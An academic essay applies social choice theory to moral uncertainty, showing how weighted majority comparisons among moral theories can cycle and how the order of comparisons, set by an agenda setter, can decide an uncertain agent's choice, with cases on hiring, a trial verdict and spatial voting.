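# Agenda control and path dependence in sequential choice among moral theories

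## Moral theories as voters, and how their majorities can cycle

Moral uncertainty means having some confidence in each of several conflicting moral theories. A morally uncertain person can know every relevant fact and still not know what to do. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do either way, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

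One proposal for people like Alice is to let the theories vote. Each moral theory ranks the options and gets a weight equal to how likely the agent thinks it is to be true, and the agent goes by the weighted majority. But majorities can cycle, with option A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the agent compares options two at a time and keeps the winner each time, the final choice may then depend on which pair is compared first. The agenda is the list of options together with the order of the comparisons, and path dependence is the sensitivity of the final choice to that order. Whoever sets the agenda for a morally uncertain agent can therefore have some influence over what the agent does without changing any of the agent's moral beliefs.

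The usual measure of confidence in a theory is a credence, a number from 0 to 1, with the credences in rival theories summing to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden as externalists, who hold that what an agent ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on her beliefs about them. If they are right, a vote among theories cannot settle what she ought to do. The reply is that nobody can easily find out which principles are true, that people have to act anyway, and that doing what one believes to be right has some merit.

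### Why the agent cannot always add up expected moral value

For uncertainty about facts there is a standard recipe: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up, and choose the option with the highest total. Many philosophers want to treat moral uncertainty the same way. As *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) puts their claim, if maximizing expected utility is rational when the facts are uncertain, then maximizing expected choiceworthiness is rational when morality is. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. With theories T1, T2 and so on, the expected choiceworthiness of option A is

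credence in T1 × choiceworthiness of A on T1 + credence in T2 × choiceworthiness of A on T2 + …

This sum needs numbers, and not all moral theories provide them. An ordinal theory ranks options but does not specify how much better one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is plausibly of this kind: murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. Any numbers in the right order represent such a theory equally well. If a theory ranks A above B above C, we can score them 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 2 and 1. Suppose the agent has half her credence in this theory and half in another that scores the options 0, 2 and 1. B has the highest expectation if we use the first set of scores, and A does if we use the second.

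A second difficulty remains even when every theory measures the gaps between options. Utilitarianism can do this because it ranks gambles as well as sure things. If saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two, then the step from saving one to saving two is as large as the step from saving none to saving one. But this fixes the sizes of the steps only relative to one another within the theory, and the unit remains arbitrary. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in a theory that scores A at 10 and B at 0, and 40% in a theory that scores A at 0 and B at 10. Weighted by credence, A wins 6 to 4. Doubling all the second theory's scores doesn't change the content of that theory, but B then wins 8 to 6. The agent therefore needs an intertheoretic comparison, which relates how much is at stake on one theory to how much is at stake on the other. Whether such comparisons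 make sense is a hard question. For example, a rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty and utilitarianism requires it, and it is difficult to see what would show that more is at stake on one theory than on the other.

Jacob Ross wrote that denying such comparisons between theories would imply "the near impotence of practical reason". Others, such as Edward Gracely, concluded that the agent should follow whichever theory is most likely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues argue instead that the comparisons are often meaningful, and they offer a way to put theories on a common scale when the comparisons are not. That method works only for theories that measure how much better one option is than another. Purely ordinal theories only rank options, so for these MacAskill and colleagues use voting methods.

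### The analogy with voting

MacAskill developed the analogy in a 2016 article, which became the basis of the book's third chapter. Social choice theory studies how to combine many individuals' preferences into one decision. Voting theory is, roughly, the part that deals with voters who only rank the candidates and whose strengths of preference can't be compared. An agent with ordinal theories has the same kind of problem. The theories correspond to voters, their rankings of the options to ballots, and a rule for acting under moral uncertainty to a voting system, so the agent can draw on two centuries of results about elections.

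The analogy between theories and voters is imperfect. Unlike citizens, who usually count equally, theories need to be weighted by credence, much as member states can have votes in proportion to population. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, picture this as a parliament with one delegate for each percentage point of credence. A theorem about equal voters then applies directly to the delegates, and so to the weighted theories they represent. Fractions of a per cent only require a bigger parliament. Strategic voting, a constant worry in real elections, doesn't arise as long as the agent reads off the rankings, since she knows how each theory ranks the options and no theory can misreport its ranking. A real agent's theories also differ in the kind of information they supply, since some are ordinal and some are not, whereas voting theory normally assumes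 that all voters supply the same kind.

The voting rule at issue here is pairwise majority. Option A beats option B when the theories that rank A above B have more total credence than the theories that rank B above A. The difference between the two totals is the margin, and theories that rank the two options level contribute to neither side. This is what List, in *Social Choice Theory*, calls weighted majority rule, with credences as the weights. An option that beats every other option in such comparisons is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who advocated pairwise majority voting in 1785. (List's own definition is a little looser and lets a Condorcet winner tie.)

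There is a strong case for majority rule when choosing between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike, and responds positively when a voter changes sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that unequal weights violate the equal treatment of voters, but Newberry and Ord's delegates restore it because each has one vote.

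A more familiar rule, My Favourite Option, gives the same result. It chooses the option most likely to be right. When only A and B are available, A is right according to exactly those theories that rank it at least as high as B. Theories that rank the two equally add the same probability to each, so the option more likely to be right is always the one that wins the pairwise majority.

With three options, My Favourite Option and pairwise majority can disagree. In one of the book's cases, a judge called Julia must pass a verdict on Smith, who is almost certainly innocent, while a crowd outside waits to riot if he goes free. She can find him guilty (A), call for a retrial (B) or find him innocent (C). She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks A above B above C, 34% in a common-sense morality that ranks B above C above A, and 31% in a deontological theory that ranks C above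 B above A. My Favourite Option picks the guilty verdict, which has the most credence as a first choice, at 35%. Yet the guilty verdict loses to each of the other options by 65 to 35. The retrial also beats the innocent verdict, by 69 to 31, so it is the Condorcet winner. MacAskill and colleagues think the retrial is plainly the better choice, because Julia is certain that it is at least second best. In this case, pairwise majority seems to be the better rule.

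### A circle of majorities

Julia was lucky to have a Condorcet winner. In the case the book calls Hiring Decision, a sales manager named Jason has to choose among three applicants. Applicant A is a single mother with no other prospect of work. Applicant B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with a strong CV. Applicant C is a young Black man from a poor background who has other options for work. Jason divides his credence among three views:

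- 30% in a virtue theory on which hiring the single mother is the compassionate thing to do and positive discrimination is disrespectful. It ranks A above B above C.
- 30% in a non-consequentialist view on which only qualification for the job counts. It ranks B above C above A.
- 40% in a consequentialist view on which he should do whatever most benefits society. It ranks C above A above B.

| Comparison | Theories in favour | Credence for | Credence against |
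|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | virtue theory, consequentialism | 70% | 30% |
| B over C | virtue theory, non-consequentialism | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | non-consequentialism, consequentialism | 70% | 30% |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is a majority cycle, so no applicant is a Condorcet winner. Whichever applicant Jason hires, he will think it more likely than not that one particular rejected applicant would have been better.

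Each of the three theories ranks the applicants consistently. The cycle appears because a different pair of theories forms the majority in each comparison, and no single theory supports all three verdicts. MacAskill and colleagues find it intuitive that C should get the job, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and C tops the one with the most credence. That may well be right, but choosing C requires a further rule, because Jason has 60% credence that B is better than C and pairwise majority therefore cannot select C.

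Condorcet described this pattern with a third of the voters holding each of the three rotated rankings, so that every majority is two to one. Newberry and Ord use the same three-way split to show that their moral parliament can give circular verdicts across separate choices. They call this a major theoretical defect and add that My Favourite Option shares it. It must, because given two options at a time, that rule is the same as pairwise majority.

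Cycles can also arise without such neat rotations. In another of the book's cases, a military commander, Jane, has to get aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed (C), or equip her soldiers so heavily that no enemy soldier survives (D). She divides her credence among five theories, from utilitarianism to a thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, which differ by degrees over whose deaths count and when killing is worse than letting die. None has more than 5/16 of her credence. The case serves another purpose in the book, but its majorities also form a cycle. In sixteenths of her credence, A beats B by 11 to 5, B beats C by 12 to 4, C beats D by 10 to 6, and D beats A by 11 to 5.

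Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 puts the trouble in a wider setting. Arrow listed five conditions on a rule for combining rankings of three or more options and proved that no rule meets them all. List notes that pairwise majority meets every one of them except the demand that the combined result be a consistent ordering, and that the theorem also covers conflicting value rankings inside a single decision-maker. So Jason's circle is the price of keeping the other four conditions. (With credences as weights, one of those four, the ban on dictators, holds only as long as no theory has more than half the credence.)

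### Why the exact credences hardly matter

If three theories have the rotated rankings and each has less than half the credence, then any two of them together have more than half. Each of the three comparisons sets two theories against one, so the two always win. The majorities therefore cycle however unevenly the credence is divided, as long as each theory has less than half.

Suppose the agent has 49% credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C, 49% in one that ranks B above C above A, and 2% in one that ranks C above A above B. A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49. The same options would win if credence were split equally among the three theories. A theory with 2% credence has little effect on an expected-value sum unless it assigns enormous stakes to the choice, but here it casts the deciding vote in two of the three comparisons.

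The agent is 98% sure that B is better than C, yet C has the same standing in the cycle as A and B, because each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. If she dropped the 2% theory and split her credence evenly between the remaining two, both would rank C below B, and A would tie with both B and C. Some voting rules distinguish a 98 to 2 majority from a 51 to 49 one, but pairwise majority alone depends only on which option wins each comparison.

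Each way of dividing credence among the three theories corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty in one theory at each corner. The majorities cycle inside the smaller triangle formed by joining the midpoints of the sides, which covers a quarter of the area. Within this smaller triangle, the agent can change her credences considerably without changing any majority.

### When no cycle can arise

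The credences leave that inner triangle when one theory holds more than half of the total. If that theory ranks the options strictly, meaning without ties, it wins every comparison alone. The majority ranking is then the same as that theory's ranking, which has no cycles, and its top option is the Condorcet winner, but the other theories no longer have any influence. Newberry and Ord use the phrase "dictatorship by majority" for a parliament that decides by simple plurality, and it fits here too.

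The word "strictly" is needed. Suppose a permissive theory on which A, B and C are equally acceptable has 60% credence, and the remaining 40% is divided 14, 13 and 13 among the three rotated rankings. The permissive theory abstains, so the others decide the three votes by 27 to 13, 27 to 13 and 26 to 14, and the majorities cycle again. Moral theories that rank many options equally are common enough for this to matter.

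To prevail, a ranking needs more than half of the agent's total credence behind it. Two versions of utilitarianism that have 30% credence each and rank the available options identically therefore act as a single block of 60%. Pairwise majority gives the same result whether the agent counts them as one theory or two. This is an advantage over My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the theory in which one has most credence. Under that rule, a theory can lose first place merely because the agent notices that it comes in two versions.

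Majority cycles are also impossible when the theories' rankings are single-peaked, as the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each theory ranks options lower the further they lie from its favourite in either direction. List gives the example of tax rates, where a libertarian and a socialist favour different rates, but each dislikes a rate more the further it is from their own. Black also proved that, when rankings are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

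With credences as weights, the agent finds the median by adding up credence from one end of the line until the total passes one half. In Julia's case, the guilty verdict is on the left, the retrial in the middle and the innocent verdict on the right. All three rankings are single-peaked because no theory ranks the retrial last. The theories that favour the guilty verdict hold 35% of the credence, and adding those that favour the retrial brings the total to 69%, so the retrial is the median and must win. It beats the guilty verdict with the 65% held by theories that favour the retrial or the innocent verdict, and beats the innocent verdict with the 69% already counted.

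Jason's applicants cannot be arranged in such a line, because whichever applicant is in the middle, one of his three theories ranks that person last. They fail even the weaker condition that Amartya Sen identified in 1966, which requires only that among any three options there be one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. In Hiring Decision, every applicant comes first on one theory, second on another and last on the third.

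How often moral theories meet these conditions depends on the choice. When the choice is how much of one's income to give away or how heavily to tax carbon, the options fall on a natural line, and most theories plausibly have a single peak somewhere along it. Jason's applicants, by contrast, differ in need, qualifications and social background, and each of his theories ranks them by a different mix of these. Among people, discussion may help. List reports a hypothesis that group deliberation brings preferences closer to single-peakedness by getting participants to focus on one shared dimension, and evidence from deliberative opinion polls is consistent with it. Deliberation cannot change an agent's moral theories in this way. She can shift her credence among them or think of new options, but each theory's ranking of the old options stays the same.

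## How the order of comparisons decides the outcome

Jason still has to hire somebody. A natural way is to compare two applicants, drop the loser, and compare the winner with the applicant who is left. With a longer list, he would keep comparing the current winner with the next option until none were left. We can call this the elimination procedure. Duncan Black described it in 1948 as "ordinary committee procedure", in which one member makes a motion, another moves an amendment, the committee votes between the two, and the winner faces the next amendment. The procedure is appealing partly because it is fast. Ten options make 45 pairs, but it takes only nine comparisons.

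Suppose that no comparison ends in a tie and that Jason decides each one by the weighted majority for that pair alone. An agent who looked ahead might sometimes decide differently.

### Jason's three possible orders

In the case from MacAskill and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With three applicants, the choice of the first pair determines the order of comparisons.

| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Jason hires |
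|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A, 70 to 30 | A against C | C, 70 to 30 |
| B against C | B, 60 to 40 | B against A | A, 70 to 30 |
| C against A | C, 70 to 30 | C against B | B, 60 to 40 |

The applicant who enters last always gets the job. Suppose Jason holds C back until the end. Only B beats C, but B has to face A first and loses. C then faces A and wins. The same thing happens whichever applicant comes last, because each loses to exactly one other, who loses to the third.

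Jason would probably not notice anything wrong, because in any order he sees two clear majorities and then has a winner. He always skips the comparison between his hire and the person he dropped first, which is the only one his hire would have lost. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, makes the point for lists of any length. The procedure shows that the final winner beats one earlier option and every later one, so it cannot reveal a cycle.

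The order makes no difference when there is a Condorcet winner. Julia's retrial beats both of her other verdicts, so it wins as soon as it enters and no later option can beat it.

### How a dominated option can win

With four options, the order of comparisons can lead an agent to choose a dominated option, meaning that there is another available option that every theory the agent takes seriously ranks higher. This is worse than what happens in Jason's case, where each applicant is the best choice on one of his theories, so perhaps any hire the order produces is defensible.

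Miller has an example with three voters, which carries over to an agent who has a third of her credence in each of three theories:

- Theory 1 ranks A above B above C above D.
- Theory 2 ranks B above C above D above A.
- Theory 3 ranks C above D above A above B.

All three theories rank C above D. Suppose the agent compares C with B, then the winner with A, and then the winner of that comparison with D. B beats C because theories 1 and 2 rank it higher. A beats B because theories 1 and 3 rank it higher. D beats A because theories 2 and 3 rank it higher. She ends up with D, although C was available from the start and she is certain that C is better.

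Three majority decisions in a row can leave the agent worse off on every theory because pairwise majority counts only whether each step moves her up or down a theory's ranking, not how many places it moves her. Each theory supports two of the steps and opposes one, which takes her from first place to last. On theory 1, she climbs from third place to first and then falls to last. On theory 2, she goes from second place to first, then to last, then up to third. On theory 3, she falls from first place to last and climbs back only to second. She finishes one place below her starting point on all three.

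The example is less contrived than it looks, because one small addition turns Jason's case into it. Suppose he could also hire C but, for no reason, make him wait an unpaid month before starting. Each of Jason's theories would presumably rank this just below hiring C promptly. If we call the delayed hire D, his three rankings match the three above. With his credences, the same order of comparisons gives majorities of 60 to 40 for B over C, 70 to 30 for A over B, and 70 to 30 for D over A, so Jason hires C after a pointless delay. The same thing can happen with any cycle of three options if a slightly worse copy of one is added. The original first loses to the option that beats it, that option loses to the third, and the third loses to the copy.

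An agent is unlikely to reach this result by accident. Four options can be compared in twelve orders, since swapping the first two makes no difference. In the three-theory example, B wins in five of them, A and C in three each, and D in one. Somebody who knows which options beat which can find the order that makes D win in a minute or so.

### The options that some order can select

How far this power extends depends on the top cycle, the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside it. When there is a Condorcet winner, it forms the top cycle by itself. In the example with four options, the top cycle contains all of them, because A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

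Under the elimination procedure, there is an order that makes an option win if and only if the option belongs to the top cycle. Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, analysed the effects of voting order by treating options as points and drawing an arrow from each option to those it beats.

First, nothing outside the top cycle can win. A member of the top cycle eventually enters the comparisons, and if the current winner is an outsider, the member beats it. After that, only another member can replace it.

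Second, every member of the top cycle wins in some order. If the top cycle has only one member, that member always wins. Otherwise, a single circle of victories runs through all the members. To build it, start with any smaller circle among them and try to add another member:

- If that member beats some options in the circle and loses to others, then somewhere in the circle an option that beats it comes just before an option that it beats. The new member fits between those two.
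- If no remaining member fits like this, each of them either beats the whole circle or loses to the whole circle. Some member that loses to the circle must then beat some member that beats the circle. Otherwise the top cycle would contain a smaller set whose members beat everything outside it, which its definition rules out. These two members fit into the circle together.

The agenda setter repeats this step until the circle is complete. The setter can then choose any option in the circle as the intended winner and list the options from there so that each beats the next. After eliminating any options outside the top cycle, the setter introduces the listed options in reverse order. Each newcomer beats the current winner, and the intended winner enters last. In the four-option example, the list starting from D is D, A, B, C. Reversing it gives C, B, A, D, the order that led the agent to the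 dominated option.

The theorem also implies that an adviser cannot make an option outside the top cycle win by rearranging the comparisons. Moving these outside options around does not change the result either. Within the top cycle, entering later helps an option. If it wins from a given place, it also wins from any later place, because the rival it then meets is either the one it beat before or one it went on to beat. Neither of the first two members of the top cycle to enter can win, because one eliminates the other and the survivor must still lose to some member that has yet to enter. The elimination procedure therefore violates one of May's conditions, that a rule should treat options alike, even though every step is a majority decision.

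The option that enters last doesn't always win, though. In the order A, B, C, D, option C beats A and then D. In the order A, D, B, C, option B also enters third and wins.

The format of the comparisons also affects the outcome. Suppose the agent pairs off the four options, as in the semi-finals of a tournament, and then compares the two winners. She gets C if she pairs A with B and C with D, and B from either of the other pairings. D can't win, because the winner has to beat two options and D beats only A. No dominated option can win a four-option tournament of this kind. If D beat two options, then C, which every theory ranks above D, would beat those two as well as D. C would then be a Condorcet winner, which wins whatever the pairings.

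So far the list of options has stayed fixed. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) define agenda control more broadly, as power over which options go on the list as well as their order, with one default option that must always be included. They assume a space of infinitely many options, but Jason's case is enough to show the effect of the default. Suppose A already has the job on a temporary contract, so keeping A is the default, and suppose the default has to enter last, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires. If B and C are both on the list, B beats C and then loses to A. A setter who wants C can leave B off the list, since C beats A. A setter who wants B cannot get B, because B must face A at the end and will lose. Feld and colleagues point out that when the default comes last, the setter can obtain only the default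 or an option that beats it.

### Accepting or rejecting options one at a time

Agents often consider options one at a time, saying yes or no to each, instead of comparing them in pairs. The first yes ends the process, and an agent who rejects all but the last option gets that one, which is usually the status quo. This is the successive procedure, which many parliaments in continental Europe use for rival bills. It needs a standard for saying yes, and Miller considers two.

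On the stricter standard, a voter supports an option only if it is their favourite among all those still available. A morally uncertain agent therefore accepts an option only if theories with more than half of her credence rank it above every other remaining option. Jason always rejects the first applicant, because no applicant is the first choice of theories with more than 40% of his credence. He then chooses between the other two. If A comes up first, he hires B. If B comes up first, he hires C, and if C comes up first, he hires A. Whoever sets the order can therefore get a particular applicant hired by first putting forward the person who beats them.

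Julia's case is more worrying, because her majorities do not cycle. If she considers the retrial first, she rejects it, since it is the favourite of only one theory, in which she has 34% credence. Innocent then beats guilty by 65% to 35%, even though she has 69% credence that a retrial would be better than an innocent verdict. If she considers either verdict first, she rejects it and ends up with the retrial. The order can therefore matter under the successive procedure even when there is a Condorcet winner, whereas under the elimination procedure it can matter only when there is none.

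The second standard is to accept anything better than the status quo. Suppose all three of Jason's theories rank leaving the post empty last. Then he hires the first applicant he considers. If the first proposal is "C, after a pointless month's delay", he accepts that. This standard therefore favors early options, while the stricter one favored late options. Miller calls the successive procedure "quite erratic" for this reason. The second standard is probably closer to how busy people decide, so its sensitivity to order matters even for agents whose theories never produce a cycle.

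### Path independence

Kenneth Arrow thought that a good method of collective choice should not depend on the order in which people take up the options. Circumstances change which options are available, and he wanted a democratic system to be able to adapt without the route affecting its choices. This was part of the case for requiring a consistent ordering, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls Social Ordering. It is the only condition of Arrow's theorem that pairwise majority fails. If the majorities do form an ordering with a single option at the top, that option beats every other and wins from any starting point.

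If independence from the route is the goal, it is natural to ask for it directly. Plott (1973) did so, giving several sets of axioms for what the article calls path independence and relating them to the usual postulates of rational choice. The idea is that we can divide the options into groups, choose from each group, and then choose among the winners. The result should be the same as if we had chosen from all the options at once. If S and T are two sets of options, and choice(S) stands for whatever the rule selects from S, the condition is

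choice(S ∪ T) = choice(choice(S) ∪ choice(T)).

Here S ∪ T is the set of options in either group. Jason's majorities cannot satisfy this condition. If he groups A with B, A survives and then loses to C. If he groups B with C, B survives and then loses to A. Whomever he would pick from all three at once, at least one of these groupings gives a different answer.

Whether path independence requires a complete ordering, as Arrow's argument might suggest, depends on whether the rule may keep more than one option. One rule that may do so keeps every option that at least one theory ranks first among those present. This rule is path independent because a theory's favourite in the full list is also its favourite in whichever group contains it, so it survives the first round and is still the favourite in the second. The rule also eliminates the pointless delay, which no theory ranks first when hiring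 C promptly is available. But it keeps all three of Jason's applicants, so it does not help him choose among them.

If a path-independent rule must always select exactly one option, it has to follow a ranking. Its choices between pairs can't cycle, because a cycle would make the outcome depend on the order of comparisons, as it did for Jason. Those choices therefore rank the options from top to bottom. Going through the list pair by pair leads to the top-ranked option, and path independence requires the rule to choose the same option from the whole list. Jason can therefore have path independence if he accepts a rule that doesn't always select exactly one applicant, or if he finds a single ranking of the applicants. He can't have a path-independent rule that always selects exactly one applicant and agrees with pairwise majority whenever he compares two.

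### Thinking in order and acting in order

How much the order matters depends on what is being ordered. In the mildest case, the agent knows all the options, they all remain available while she thinks, and the order is only the order in which she considers them. Jason could protect himself from surprise by making the one comparison he skipped, and an agent with four options would have three skipped comparisons to make. The extra comparison would show Jason the cycle, and he would then know that the result of elimination reflects the order he happened to use. He would still need some other way to choose.

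Conclusions can depend on order even when nobody leaves out a comparison. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, describes an agent who considers propositions one at a time and follows her initial inclination on each, unless what she has already accepted settles the matter. Suppose Jason decides this way and is inclined to accept "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", but also believes that "better than" cannot form a cycle. After he accepts any two of the three, he has to reject the last. If the last is "C is better than A", he ends with A above B above C, the ranking of his virtue theory. If it is one of the other two, he ends with the ranking of either his non-consequentialist or his consequentialist theory. Whoever chooses the order here in effect chooses which theory Jason follows.

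*The Condorcet set* generalises the point to majority voting on any set of connected issues. It collects every consistent set of answers that some order of voting would produce, and uses the number of these sets to measure how much the outcome could depend on the order. By this measure, Jason has three possible outcomes out of six possible rankings.

List argues that path dependence in an individual goes with certain failures of perfect rationality, whereas a group can be path-dependent even if every member is perfectly rational. Jason seems to fall in between. Each of his theories is consistent, like each member of such a group. His credences are consistent too. He is 70% confident that A is better than B, 60% confident that B is better than C, and 70% confident that C is better than A. Each theory makes exactly two of these statements true, so the three credences have to add up to 200%,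 and they do. He becomes inconsistent only when he treats "probably better" as "better" in his reasoning or actions.

In a second kind of case, the options come to light one at a time. Miller, writing about committees, distinguishes procedures that work this way from those in which members make all their proposals before any voting starts. An agent who knows the agenda in advance can work out where it leads, but one who learns it step by step can do little except compare each new option with the one she has. Suppose applications reach Jason a week apart, in the order A, B, C. He prefers A to B, then C to A, and as far as he knows C is the best applicant so far. But if B is still looking for work, Jason has 60% credence that he should offer B the job instead of C. If he did, he would then have 70% credence that he should switch to A. Since he prefers C to A, going back to rejected options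 gives him no natural place to stop.

In the third kind of case, each comparison is a choice with consequences. Jason has to reject the loser of each comparison before the next applicant arrives, and the people he rejects take jobs elsewhere. He may discover the cycle afterwards, but by then the applicant who beats his final choice is no longer available. If he can switch back, he may have to give something up each time, and repeated trades around a cycle can then add up to a sure loss.

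The order can decide the outcome even when nobody is scheming. List uses "agenda-setter" for whoever determines the order, and gives the example of a government that first commits itself to low taxes. If it honours the commitment, it must later turn down spending that it would have approved had the spending come up first. Somebody may have planned that order, but a sudden crisis or an old precedent could have produced the same one. A manipulator needs to know which options beat which to aim at a particular result, but an order set by chance still influences what the agent chooses. Jason hires C if he goes through his pile of applications in alphabetical order, and A if somebody has turned the pile upside down.

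## Why cycles can spread across a whole space of options

Whoever orders Jason's comparisons has only three applicants to work with, but many moral choices offer a continuum of options. Someone deciding what to do with her income can give away any share of it, and can direct any share of the gift to animals rather than people. Each plan is a point on a plane whose axes are these two shares. Black's theorem guarantees a winner when options lie along a line and rankings are single-peaked, but there is no such guarantee on a plane. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if no option is unbeaten, any two options on the plane belong to a common majority cycle. An agenda setter who can propose anything could then lead the voters from any option to any other.

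McKelvey's theorem assumes that each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two options is nearer to it. To apply it to a morally uncertain agent, we replace voters with theories and votes with credence. We would still need to show that moral theories rank options by something like distance.

### Median lines and Plott's symmetry

Suppose there is an odd number of voters. Given two options x and y, each voter prefers the one on their side of the line that runs midway between x and y, at right angles to the line joining them.

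A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. There is one in every direction, and each passes through at least one ideal point. An option x that lies off a median line loses to an option y on the straight path from x to its mirror image across the line, just short of the image. The line midway between x and y is parallel to the median line and slightly on x's side of it, so every voter whose ideal point is on or beyond the median line is closer to y. Because the number of voters is odd, fewer than half have ideal points on x's side of the median line, so a majority prefers y.

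An unbeaten option must therefore lie on every median line. Miller (2014) shows in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that any option on every median line is also unbeaten, and that such an option is a Condorcet winner and some voter's ideal point. But there are infinitely many median lines, and they rarely all cross at one point.

Charles Plott worked out in 1967 how restrictive the conditions for a stable option are. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates his result for a finite number of voters with differentiable utility functions, at most one of whom has the option as an ideal point. The option is stable against nearby proposals if and only if the remaining voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions. When preferences depend on distance, the ideal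 points in each pair lie on a straight line through the option, on opposite sides of it. Miller adds that the majority then always agrees with the voter in the middle, so no cycle can arise anywhere.

A slight change in one voter's preferences can destroy this symmetry. Saari (1997) illustrates this with five voters in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*. For example, if one voter is at (0, 0) and the others are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the option (0, 0) beats every other. But if the voter at (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.1), the line from that voter to the one at (−1, 0) is a median line that passes just above (0, 0). So (0, 0) loses by 3 votes to 2 to options just across the line, and no other option lies on every median line either.

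A stable point can exist even when Plott's condition fails, if several voters share an ideal point. McKelvey and colleagues give a case with two voters at the same point and three others around it. The outer voters do not form opposing pairs, yet the shared point is stable because at most two of them can prefer any given rival proposal. This exception matters when the votes are credences, since a theory with 40% credence is like 40 out of 100 voters sharing an ideal point. If three other theories have 20% each and their ideal points surround it, the first theory's ideal point beats every alternative by at least 60 to 40. Small shifts in the theories' ideal points do not change this.

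### A walk out of the triangle

Three voters can be enough to leave no stable winner. Suppose voter 1's ideal point is at (0, 0), voter 2's is at (1, 0) and voter 3's is at (0.5, 0.866), forming a triangle with sides of length 1. Each side of the triangle, extended in both directions, is a median line because two voters lie on it and only one lies off it. The three lines have no common point, so every option loses to some other option.

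We start at the centre of the triangle and reflect across the line joining voters 1 and 2, then the line joining 1 and 3, then the line joining 2 and 3.

| Option | Distance from centre | From voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (0.5, 0.289) | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Across 1–2: (0.5, −0.289) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Across 1–3: (−0.5, 0.289) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
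| Across 2–3: (1.5, 1.443) | 1.53 | 2.08 | 1.53 | 1.15 |

Each reflection keeps the option at the same distance from two voters and moves it much further from the third. If the setter stops just short of the mirror image, the two voters are slightly better off and approve the change. Stopping 1% short each time puts the successive options 0.57, 0.99 and 1.51 from the centre, almost the same distances as with exact reflections. The first vote moves the option about 0.001 closer to voters 1 and 2 and 0.57 further from voter 3.

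Every option after the start is dominated, because it lies outside the triangle and the nearest point on the triangle's edge is closer to all three voters. By the end, every voter is also worse off than at the start, since each was 0.58 away and the nearest is now 1.15 away. They would vote unanimously to return to the centre, which would complete a cycle. The same thing happened in Miller's example with four options, but here the losses can grow without limit. Going round the three lines again in the same order leaves the option 2.00, 2.52 and 3.00 away from the three voters.

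The same walk works for three theories with 49%, 49% and 2% of the credence, since any two of them still outvote the third.

### From one walk to every pair of options

The setter can get from any option to any target by moving outwards until every voter is closer to the target than to the current option, and then proposing the target. It remains only to prove that another outward move is always available and that the moves do not shrink towards zero.

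In the triangle, this takes a little arithmetic. Suppose the current option and the centre are on the same side of one of the three lines, at distances a and b from it. Measured at right angles to the line, they are a − b apart before the reflection and a + b apart after it, while the distance between them along the line stays the same. The reflection therefore adds

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

to the square of the option's distance from the centre. The centre is 0.289 from each line, so b is 0.289. For the option, count distances from the lines as positive on the triangle's side and negative on the other. Wherever the option is, its three distances add up to the triangle's height, 0.866, so at least one of them is 0.289 or more. Reflecting across that line adds at least 4 × 0.289 × 0.289, or one third, to the squared distance. Stopping short of the mirror image gives up as little of this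 as the setter likes, so the option can travel as far out as the setter wants.

The path often does not need to go far. Suppose the setter wants to reach (2, 0.289), another dominated option. After the three steps in the table, voters 1 and 2 are closer to this target than to the current option, so the setter can reach it with a fourth vote.

Miller gives a similar argument for any odd number of voters without a stable winner. Three of the median lines form a triangle around the centre of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Any option is on the same side of at least one of these three lines as the centre, and reflecting the option across that line moves it further from the centre. The size of the yolk limits how much further out a single step can go, but McKelvey's theorem sets no limit on the number of steps.

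Palfrey (2005) notes in the memoir *Richard Drummond McKelvey* that McKelvey's proof was constructive, meaning that it gives a procedure an agenda setter could follow. The proof also changed how theorists saw Condorcet's cycle of three options, which had seemed a curiosity for almost two centuries.

With a short list of options, the elimination procedure at least rules out everything outside the top cycle. On the plane, by McKelvey's result, the top cycle is either a single stable option or the entire plane. If there is no stable option, the procedure is only guaranteed to end somewhere on the plane, which includes options that are very bad according to every theory.

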